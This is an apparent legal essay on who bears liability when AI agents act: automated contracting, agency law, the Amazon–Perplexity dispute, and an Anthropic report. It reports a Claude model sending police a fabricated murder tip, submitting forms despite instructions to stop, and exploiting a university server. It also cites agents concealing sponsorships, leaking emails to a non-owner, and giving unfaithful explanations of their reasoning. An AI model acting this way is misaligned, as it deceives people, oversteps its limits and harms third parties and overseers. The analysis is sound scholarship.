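The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has enacted, deals with the objection that no human agreed to the contract. The term "electronic agent" in the Act covers a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of the programs' actions or saw the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. An American council could not refuse to pay for the chairs merely because nobody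 had read the order.

Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, so the phone call about the budget would still matter. Section 10 lets an individual undo some errors, such as typing 40 instead of 4, if the other side's program gave him no chance to correct the error and he acts promptly. Section 10 wouldn't help the council, which is not an individual and whose own software made the error.

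The Act's drafters wrote in their commentary that an electronic agent is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They were thinking of programs that stay within preset instructions, but they recognized that autonomous ones might appear during the Act's life and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which takes effect only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A party cannot avoid responsibility solely because the result was unexpected. The council would therefore be responsible for the chairs, though it could argue that it never used a calendar agent to buy furniture.

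Under another article of the model law, the other side may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. After the phone call, the supplier should have known. But the council would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to overspend, which will become harder as more people learn that AI agents sometimes ignore written instructions.

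### When both sides use software

If the supplier's own software accepted the order and nobody at the supplier noticed it, a court would have no sales manager whose knowledge it could examine. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the supply of market prices, and most offers disappeared from the exchange. Quoine's system then began closing the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, which meant buying ether at whatever price was available. B2C2's program sold them ether at its fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

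Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. The majority held that these programs did what their programmers had told them to do, so the relevant knowledge was that of the person who wrote B2C2's program. The court had to decide whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such an offer, and meant to take advantage. It could consider what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for when the program lacked market data, with no plan to exploit a mistake. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

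Lord Mance dissented. He would have allowed the trades to be reversed, because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Under the majority's test, the supplier can probably keep its £4,800. The programmer who wrote its sales software presumably meant it to accept customers' orders, not to take advantage of councils that overspend. The programmer would not have known about the officer's £1,000 budget even if she had put it in an email that the software received.

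The test is difficult to apply to an AI agent. If the supplier's agent is a language model told to maximise profit, it might detect a mistaken order and accept it, though nobody planned this. Looking for the programmer's intention would then favour the supplier for no good reason. Lord Mance's approach suits such agents better, since a court can ask what a reasonable salesperson would have realised from the same emails. The UN model law takes a similar approach, based on what the other side should have known.

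### Orders beyond the council's own limits

Neither apparent authority nor the tool rule can give a public body powers that Parliament has withheld. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991), the House of Lords held that councils had no power to enter interest-rate swaps, which in that case were largely bets on future rates. The contracts were void, so the banks could not enforce them. A swap that an AI agent arranged for a council would also be void.

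The council's £50,000 threshold is different because the council set it for itself. Under section 135 of the Local Government Act 1972, a supplier need not check whether a council has followed its standing orders on contracts, and breaking them does not invalidate the contract. The eleventh order of road salt may therefore bind the council even though the committee never saw it. But the section does not give an officer authority she never had, so the supplier might also need to show that the council let her appear to have it.

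### Whether agency law is a useful guide

Under the tool rule, the council takes on the burdens of having a legal agent without the usual protections. A human buyer would owe the council loyalty, care, obedience and honest reports, and the council could sue him if he fell short, but software has no such duties. The council may be able to recover its money from the developer, depending on their contract and on negligence and product liability law.

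Kolt uses agency law and the economics of people who act for others to identify what can go wrong, but he does not argue that courts should treat software as a legal agent. One problem is that the agent may have more information than the person it acts for, as when it has read 30 quotations and the officer sees only one order. Another is how much discretion the agent has. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000, but doesn't say which websites it may use, when it must ask for consent or whether it may pass work to others. Kolt also asks whether the agent will be loyal to the user's interests.

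The usual remedies, incentives and monitoring, may not work on AI agents. A bonus or the threat of a fine may make a human buyer behave better, but it doesn't necessarily affect how an AI agent pursues its goal, and people may struggle to monitor an agent that works very fast. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure, and rules that divide liability among those who design, operate and use AI agents.

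Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, think the comparison fails earlier. Agency law treats each relationship as one between a principal and a legal agent, whereas several companies shape an AI agent's behaviour. In one study they cite, most of the 23 language models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Outsiders can also take control. In another experiment they cite, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone who was not their owner called the request urgent.

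They warn that people will expect an AI agent to be loyal, discreet and honest because it does the kind of work that human agents do. They want the companies that build these products to explain the risks and limitations. This seems right for consumers, because someone who uses a "shopping agent" may well assume that it looks for the best price for her, but the law of agency doesn't entitle her to that from the software.

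Both papers conclude that the law's existing remedies don't fit, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Cheong and colleagues overstate the difficulty of disclosure when they argue that it requires an agent to have access to its own reasoning. The officer may never learn exactly why the agent chose 40 chairs, but she can see from an ordinary log that it bought them.

Making software a full legal agent could also leave suppliers worse off. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who points out that a principal is not liable when a legal agent acts beyond its actual or apparent authority. If the council's AI agent had neither kind of authority, the supplier could sue only the software, which has no money. The tool rule leaves the loss with the council, which chose the software and could have capped its account at £1,000.

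### What courts have held about AI systems

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is an early case of a company denying responsibility for what its software told a customer. A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The ruling was about negligent misrepresentation, so it doesn't establish that a chatbot's promise forms a contract.

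Later that year, a federal judge in California considered whether a software company could be its customers' legal agent. In *Mobley v Workday*, a job applicant alleged that employers had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of Workday's discriminatory screening software. The judge let him pursue claims against Workday because he had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting candidates. The judge was ruling on the complaint under discrimination statutes, and did not find that Workday had discriminated. But the ruling suggests that a company that runs an AI system for someone else can sometimes be a legal agent, even though its software cannot.

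In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, still found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. It was deciding Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser.

### A website that does not want the agent

A user's permission lets an AI agent act for her, but it does not oblige a website's owner to accept the agent. On 31 October 2025 Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop using Comet's AI agents in Amazon's store (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued the next month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Amazon still wanted the agent to identify itself, which would let Amazon block it.

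In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. By her reasoning, a customer could not authorize access that Amazon had refused.

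The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the judges considered who had accessed Amazon's computers, not whether the customer's consent was enough to authorise Perplexity. They held that the customer had accessed them using the assistant, which "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Perplexity received screenshots from the customer's browser and sent instructions to the assistant, but the court did not think this meant Perplexity had entered Amazon's servers. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in.

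McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court confined its ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as in tort, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks what Amazon might now claim against those users. If they are the ones who enter the site, they may be breaking its terms.

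On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. By then Amazon was relying on contract law rather than hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case continued without the injunction, and the appeals court had not decided whether Perplexity needed Amazon's consent.

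Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised AI agent broke conditions they had agreed to. The council could receive the same message if its agent shops on a site that bans AI agents. The officer's instruction would not excuse the breach, because the council, as the account holder, would have accepted the ban.

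## Dividing responsibility among user, deployer and developer

When an AI agent orders library chairs for a council, the supplier has a contract with the council and can bill it. But an agent can also harm people who have no contract with its user, such as a firm it wrongly reports for fraud. A court then has to decide whether the user, the deployer or the developer should compensate them. Managers and journalists have often blamed someone long before the court rules, usually the employee whose name is on the approval.

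### Blaming the nearest human

In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She calls such an operator a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator takes the blame in a way that protects the system's reputation.

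One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators thought it was shut. Many early accounts blamed the operators. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height, and they had to take over when the speed readings were unreliable.

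Whether the purchasing officer fits this description depends on how much control she had. If she approved the eleventh £4,800 order because her screen didn't show the running total, she is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. If she had only ten orders a week and signed them without reading them, she had enough control and the description doesn't fit.

She had five hours to approve 400 orders, which puts her somewhere in between. She couldn't have read them all, but unlike the pilots, she had weeks to tell her manager that. Most of the blame is his if she told him and he carried on, but she deserves some of it if she said nothing because signing was easier.

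The council officer is unlikely to pay for the loss herself. In English law an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work, so an injured outsider would normally sue the council. The council could in theory recover the money from her. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords let an employer recover damages from a lorry driver who had reversed into his own father. Insurers, who were behind that claim, later agreed not to bring others like it except in cases such as collusion. She is more likely to lose her job or reputation, and a rule about compensation would do little to prevent that.

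### A tip that nobody asked for

Sometimes there is no nearby human to blame. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The best-known example is a false tip about a murder, which a model sent to the Philadelphia police on the night of 18 July.

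Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account. The company had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. One page described an unsolved killing and had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields blank and sent the form.

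A filter marked the notification email as spam, and no detective saw the tip. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. It ended the testing process that day, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police say they heard nothing until 7 October, 81 days after the tip. In its report, Anthropic gives the date as 8 October and says it told them as soon as it finished its technical review. The police called the delay unacceptable and, in a statement carried in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems sending false information to law enforcement.

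Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but a detective who opened the tip could not have known that.

Anthropic was both developer and deployer in this case and had no customer, which makes the case simple in one respect. In a hypothetical variation where the roles are separate, a florist pays a web-testing company to check that the order forms on her site work. The company's agent, which runs on a Claude model, follows a link to the police page and submits the same tip. This time a detective reads it and questions a man who lives on the street. His employer hears about it and stops giving him shifts, which costs him $10,000.

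### Making the user answer for everything

The simplest rule would make users pay for whatever their agents do, because the agents work for them. Users would then have a reason to choose agents carefully and give them clear limits. The rule would also match contract law, which generally holds users to the orders their software places.

The user often has the least control of anyone involved. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection. The user knows almost nothing about how the assistant will do this. It creates seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' AI systems. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission.

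The florist is in a similar position. She asked the agent to check her own forms and never saw the police page. Making her pay would turn the moral crumple zone into a legal rule. Holding her liable would make more sense if she had told the agent to try every form it could find, since she would then have created the risk herself.

This rule barely applies to the real case. The closest thing to a user was whoever at Anthropic set the task, and that person was presumably an employee doing their job, so the company would be responsible anyway.

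### Treating the deployer as an employer

Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not careless. Since English law does not extend it to AI systems, Parliament would have to create an equivalent.

There is a good case for holding the deployer, here the web-testing company, responsible. It decides what its agent can reach and can watch what the agent does. It charges for the work and can insure against mistakes. It could have prevented the tip by blocking the agent from submitting forms anywhere except on the florist's site, and it didn't need to know how the model works to do that.

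Anthropic's response to the real tip supports this. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Keeping a test away from live police forms did not require a better model. Anthropic also built tools that blocked every case in its report when it tested them. Tools usually do well against the failures that prompted them, so that result is weak evidence of how they will handle the next failure.

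The comparison with employment is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as part of the job. An employer can escape liability if the employee was pursuing his own purposes, as when a delivery driver takes the van to visit a friend. An AI agent that follows a stray link has no such private purpose. A court could treat everything the agent does as part of the job, or it could treat the police page as too remote from the florist's order forms to count, and the employment cases offer little help in choosing. The real tip is easier to classify, because Anthropic had set the model to perform tasks on random pages and it did so.

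A more basic difficulty is that vicarious liability requires the employee to have committed a wrong. Software cannot owe anyone a duty, so under the usual rules it has committed no wrong for the deployer to answer for.

### Treating the model as a defective product

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries that a defective product causes, and the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. For an AI agent, the manufacturer would usually be the developer. Thousands of deployers may use the same model, and only the developer can correct its behaviour for all of them at once. The developer also earns money from every use and can spread the cost of accidents across its customers.

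It is hard to say when a general-purpose model is defective. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the same words on a practice form, nobody would have complained, since the task was to make up example content. The words were harmful because the form was real, and the test's designers had chosen to run it on live websites. A jury might blame the model's failure to recognise a murder inquiry, or the decision to run the test where the model could reach one.

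In another incident from the same report, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form anyway because it expected another confirmation page. A product is easier to call defective when it doesn't follow a clear instruction to stop than when it does something its instructions never ruled out.

Product liability also covers a limited range of losses, mainly injury and property damage. The Philadelphia tip caused neither. The man in the variation lost only wages, which courts in most places are reluctant to treat as a product injury. A claim by the council over the £4,800 of unsuitable road salt would fail for the same reason, because the loss came from a bad purchase rather than an accident.

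### Judging the act without asking what the software intended

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. In Pennsylvania, a person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime when they know they have none. Someone who sent the Philadelphia tip as a hoax would have committed this offence, but Anthropic's staff didn't know about the tip, and the model is not a person. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

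In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold AI systems to objective standards. A court would compare what the software did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, or treat the software as if it had intended the foreseeable results. The people and companies behind the software would bear the consequences. Ayres and Balkin think a company should owe no less care when it replaces a human with software. If a testing company would be liable when its employee carelessly sent detectives a false tip, it should be liable when its software sends one.

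A court can address the gap in the employer comparison by judging Claude's act against what a reasonable person would do. No reasonable person would tell detectives that she had seen someone matching a description that did not exist. The court can therefore call the act wrongful without deciding whether Claude meant to deceive anyone, and the deployer can be held responsible for it.

However, an objective standard does not determine whether the florist, the testing company or Anthropic is responsible, so it needs to be paired with a rule that does. It also suits compensation better than punishment. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind for good reason, and a manager should not go to prison because a jury thinks her software behaved unreasonably. Weil's gap in the criminal law would therefore partly remain, which is probably right for ordinary accidents.

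### Giving AI agents a company of their own

Arbel and his co-authors think rules aimed only at humans will not be enough. They say AI agents already make countless decisions that no human conceives of or reviews, and that these agents sometimes pursue goals their users do not share. They therefore think the law should also give AI agents themselves a reason to behave.

One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. Identifiable humans would own it, and AI systems would run it. The owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI agents. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate.

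Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp to solve two problems of identity. The first is "thin" identity, which means linking an AI system's action to a responsible human. The certificate would do this by identifying the owner. The second is "thick" identity, which means telling one AI agent from another, and it is difficult because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Here they rely on incentives. AI agents need computing power and other resources to reach their goals, so the managers of an A-corp would share control only with agents whose goals match their own. Badly run A-corps would waste their resources and fail. The survivors would behave like single organisations with stable goals, and the prospect of paying damages would deter them from causing harm.

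Unlike software treated as a legal agent, an A-corp would have some money to pay a successful claimant, but it might not have enough. If the testing company put $500 into an A-corp and let it run the florist's checks, the man who lost $10,000 would recover a twentieth of his loss unless he could also recover money from its owners. Arbel and colleagues say that owners could be responsible where they could reasonably have averted the harm. That would help him here, but he would be relying on human liability. A legislature could require A-corps to have a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

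The certificate works best where the other side asks for it. A bank, for example, could refuse a loan application that lacked one. But a police tip form deliberately accepts anonymous messages because frightened witnesses use it, so an AI agent could send a tip without a certificate. The paper acknowledges that voluntary adoption will not be enough and discusses legal mandates.

Deterrence would probably have made no difference in July. It works only on an AI agent that weighs what it might lose, and if Anthropic is right, Claude Haiku 4.5 was just filling in a box. The case for deterrence is more persuasive for agents that run for months and manage their own budgets.

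### Comparing the payers

The table applies four questions to the case of the man who lost his shifts. It leaves out the objective standard, which helps to decide whether the act was wrongful but not who pays.

| Who pays | Could they have prevented the tip? | Did they gain from the agent's work? | Can they pay $10,000? | Can the man find them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florist, as user | Hardly, since she never saw the police page | Yes, her order forms got checked | Perhaps not | No, the tip doesn't name her |
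| Testing company, as deployer | Yes, by limiting where the agent could submit forms | Yes, through her fee | Usually, if insured | Only from logs |
| Anthropic, as developer | Partly, through training and safeguards in the model | Yes, through charges for the model | Yes | Only if he learns which model wrote the tip |
| An A-corp | Yes, if its AI managers supervised the agent properly | Yes, it would keep what it earned | Only up to its assets | Yes, if the tip carried its certificate |

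The deployer is best placed to prevent the harm. I expect the same is true for most purchasing agents, where spending caps and approved suppliers would help more than a different model. The case for making the developer pay is stronger when the model ignores a limit that the deployer set clearly. None of this helps the man if he can't find out who sent the tip, and in the real case only Anthropic could have told him.

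A court can divide responsibility among several parties. Suppose it finds the testing company 70% at fault and Anthropic 30%. In England, the man could collect the whole $10,000 from either company. If he collected it from Anthropic, Anthropic could then claim $7,000 from the testing company, but would bear that loss itself if the testing company were bankrupt. In Pennsylvania, a defendant generally pays only its own share unless it was at least 60% at fault. The man could therefore collect everything from the testing company but only $3,000 from Anthropic, so the testing company's bankruptcy would cost him $7,000. He may therefore care less about which company gets the larger share than about who bears the risk that one of them cannot pay.

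### American policy in late 2026

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. On that view, a company accused of deceiving customers could not blame its agent, just as Air Canada could not blame its chatbot. But the Commission's main statute deals with business practices and does not allow private individuals to sue, so the position would do little for someone harmed by a false police tip.

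The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, takes a similar view. But legal experts doubt whether existing law is adequate, according to Stanciuc's summary of a Bloomberg report. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and nobody can yet say whether a court would hold the developer or the deployer responsible.

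The Philadelphia case shows another weakness in relying on lawsuits, because it is hard to see who could have sued. The police lost some time, and the victim's family suffered no loss that a court would obviously compensate. Nobody outside Anthropic knew about the tip until the company disclosed it. A company that expects a lawsuit after every disclosure also has less reason to search its old logs.

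On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that delayed notification would "not be tolerated". This warning is closer to a rule than to a lawsuit, but it does not by itself create a legal duty.

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news story (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, and a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that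 its agent was capable of hacking.

The developer's test is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend, because it depends on precautions rather than intent. But the bill would not cover the Philadelphia tip, because anyone may use a public tip form, so submitting one is not hacking. The bill fits another incident in Anthropic's report much better, in which Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server and ran commands on it.

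Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. This comes closest to helping the man in the variation, who is a third party with no access to Anthropic's safety records. But the developer may have to pay for harm caused by a deployer's reckless instructions to an agent, unless it can recover some of the money.

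The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Hawley proposed with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over harm those systems cause, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. It would settle whether software is a product, a question American courts have struggled with.

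Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Yet he and Bessent both want AI companies to pay for the harm they cause. They disagree about whether courts can make the companies pay without new legislation. Hawley has the stronger argument on the false tip, although his own hacking bill would not cover it.

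### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer, so a deployer that heavily retrains a model could take on a developer's liability. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

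The directive also makes the case easier to prove, which helps claimants who don't know how a language model works. If a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

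Only individuals, not companies or councils, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. The European Commission also proposed a directive to help people prove carelessness claims involving AI. It could have covered other kinds of loss, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. If the florist's agent had sent its tip to a European police force, a man who became clinically depressed after the questioning might have a claim against the developer. If he had only lost his shifts, he would have to rely on national law and would probably need to prove that somebody had been careless.

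## Proving who decided, and repairing it afterwards

Suppose the roofing firm takes the council to court for refusing to pay its £3,000 invoice early. The purchasing officer says she read the firm's letter, but the firm suspects that nobody did. The council holds the evidence, and courts in the United States and England are reluctant to look for it.

### Why courts rarely question officials

The American rule that "the one who decides must hear" came from a dispute over stockyard fees, and the same dispute later made the rule hard to enforce. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court let the market agencies challenge the Secretary of Agriculture's account of his procedure. When he made a new order in 1939, they called him as a witness and questioned him at length about how he had studied the record, whom he had consulted and why he had disregarded an official's memorandum that favoured them.

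Justice Frankfurter wrote in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Nobody may question a judge about how he reached a judgment, and Frankfurter thought officials deserved the same respect.

The U.S. Supreme Court added the exception for bad faith thirty years later, in *Overton Park* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without making formal findings. The court said if an official makes findings at the time, challengers need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before they can question him. If he makes none, questioning him may be the only way to review the decision. The court also refused to rely on statements officials had written for the lawsuit.

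This rewards officials who write down their reasons, which made sense when doing so took some thought. An AI agent can attach a page of findings to every order. If a court treated those pages as the officer's own findings, it would shield her from questions about orders she never read. The court should therefore first establish who wrote them.

Challengers also face a circular problem, because they must show bad faith to obtain the documents that usually contain the proof of it. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), they got past it partly by luck. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to ask about citizenship in the census and said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce voting rights law. He then filed an extra memo disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time before that request. The government later agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal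 material to the record. They showed that the Secretary's policy director did not know why the Secretary wanted the question but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back.

Frankfurter's reasoning does not obviously protect an AI agent's log. He wanted to preserve the independence of a person exercising judgement, and software has no such independence. People wrote the emails that showed who had really cancelled the humanities grants, and without those emails McDonald's testimony that he was the final decider might have stood.

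### What Lord Sales would change in England

English courts decide judicial reviews mostly on written evidence. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, told government lawyers in *AI and Public Law* (November 2025) that the courts ordinarily hear no witnesses and order no disclosure of documents. They rely on the duty of candour, which requires a public authority to explain all the relevant facts to the court, even those that hurt its case.

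The duty of candour works less well if the authority doesn't understand its own system. Sales expects courts to need design documents, training manuals and more expert evidence, perhaps with cross-examination of the experts. He would apply the duty before a claim begins, because a claimant needs to know how the system works to show she has an arguable case. He would also have courts extend the time limit more readily. A claimant must normally act promptly and within three months, which leaves little time to investigate software she has never seen.

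Sales suggests that, when there are signs of a systemic problem, courts could require the authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces. Courts already draw adverse inferences when a party could call a witness but doesn't. The same approach would suit a council that could have kept a log but chose not to.

Courts usually resist new reasons from an official who had a duty to give them at the time, since even an honest official may tailor them to the challenge. Sales's most debatable suggestion is that courts should in principle be more receptive to later reasons where an automated system made the decision, because giving reasons on the spot might slow the system down. He adds that courts should take care, especially if the accountable official cannot explain the result herself.

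That argument fits older scoring systems better than today's AI agents, which can write a paragraph of reasons in seconds, so the need for speed doesn't excuse an agent that gave no reasons.

### Three records of one order

Sales also points out that automated systems can keep a good audit trail. For an order that a person approves, a useful trail has three separate records.

| Record | Fields to keep | What it can prove |
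|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Agent and model version, instructions in force, credential used, documents read, tool calls and results, times | Which action the agent took, and on what information |
| What the person saw | The exact screen, warnings, documents she opened, time on screen | What she could have known |
| What the person concluded | Her name and power to decide, her response, any rule she relied on, changes she made, her reasons in her own words | What she says she decided, and when she said it |

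The software that carries out the agent's requests should write the first record, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. The council should keep the second record as an image or an exact copy. Otherwise, a later redesign of the screen would make it impossible to know what she saw.

A shortened entry for an order of road salt might look like this:

```
{
  "order": "RS-0411",
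  "agent_did": {
    "agent": "purchasing-agent-1",
    "instruction": "Keep the depot ready for winter at a sensible cost",
    "read": ["stock report", "quotation Q-77", "quotation Q-81"],
    "proposed": "40 tonnes road salt, grade B, at £120 = £4,800"
  },
  "officer_saw": {
    "screen": "Road salt, 40 t, £4,800, approved supplier",
    "opened": [],                        // she opened no documents
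    "shown_at": "2026-12-04 16:31:02"
  },
  "officer_concluded": {
    "person": "purchasing-officer",
    "response": "approved",
    "rule_relied_on": null,              // no standing rule covers this
    "reason": null,                      // she wrote nothing
    "answered_at": "2026-12-04 16:31:08"
  }
}
```

If grade B turns out to be useless below minus five degrees, this entry will help establish who chose it. Unlike a bare approval, it shows that the agent chose the grade, that the officer's screen omitted it, and that she opened neither quotation in the six seconds before she approved. On this evidence, she did not decide which grade to buy.

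The third record is always the weakest, because she may have had a reason she didn't write down, or written one she didn't believe. Picking a reason from a menu or accepting a note the agent drafted adds almost no evidence. Changing a quantity or asking the supplier a question is better evidence, since she could hardly have done either without thinking about the order. Requiring a written reason for all 400 orders would only lead her to repeat the same sentence, so the council should ask for one only for hardship cases and unusual purchases.

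Logs also need to last. A supplier in England generally has six years to sue on a contract, so a council that deletes its logs after 90 days may lose its evidence before a dispute starts.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

A model's explanation of its action is also generated text and may not describe the process that produced the action. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

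In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

All of these models are old now, and newer models' explanations may reflect their reasons more faithfully. But a court would need evidence that this is true for the particular model and kind of task.

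People are unreliable on this too. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason. The officer's account still matters in a way the agent's does not, because the council gave her the decision and she can face consequences for lying about it.

Experiments give better evidence about the agent than its explanations do. The council could run the salt task again 100 times with the same model and documents, then 100 times without the catalogue's claim that grade B works at minus ten. If the agent chooses grade B in 90 runs with the claim and 10 without it, the claim probably influenced the original order. The council can only do this if it kept the documents and still has access to the same version of the model.

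### Adopting an unauthorised order

Once the evidence shows that nobody with the power to decide made the decision, the council may want to correct the mistake. In private law, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act, which means adopting it later so that it counts as authorised from the start.

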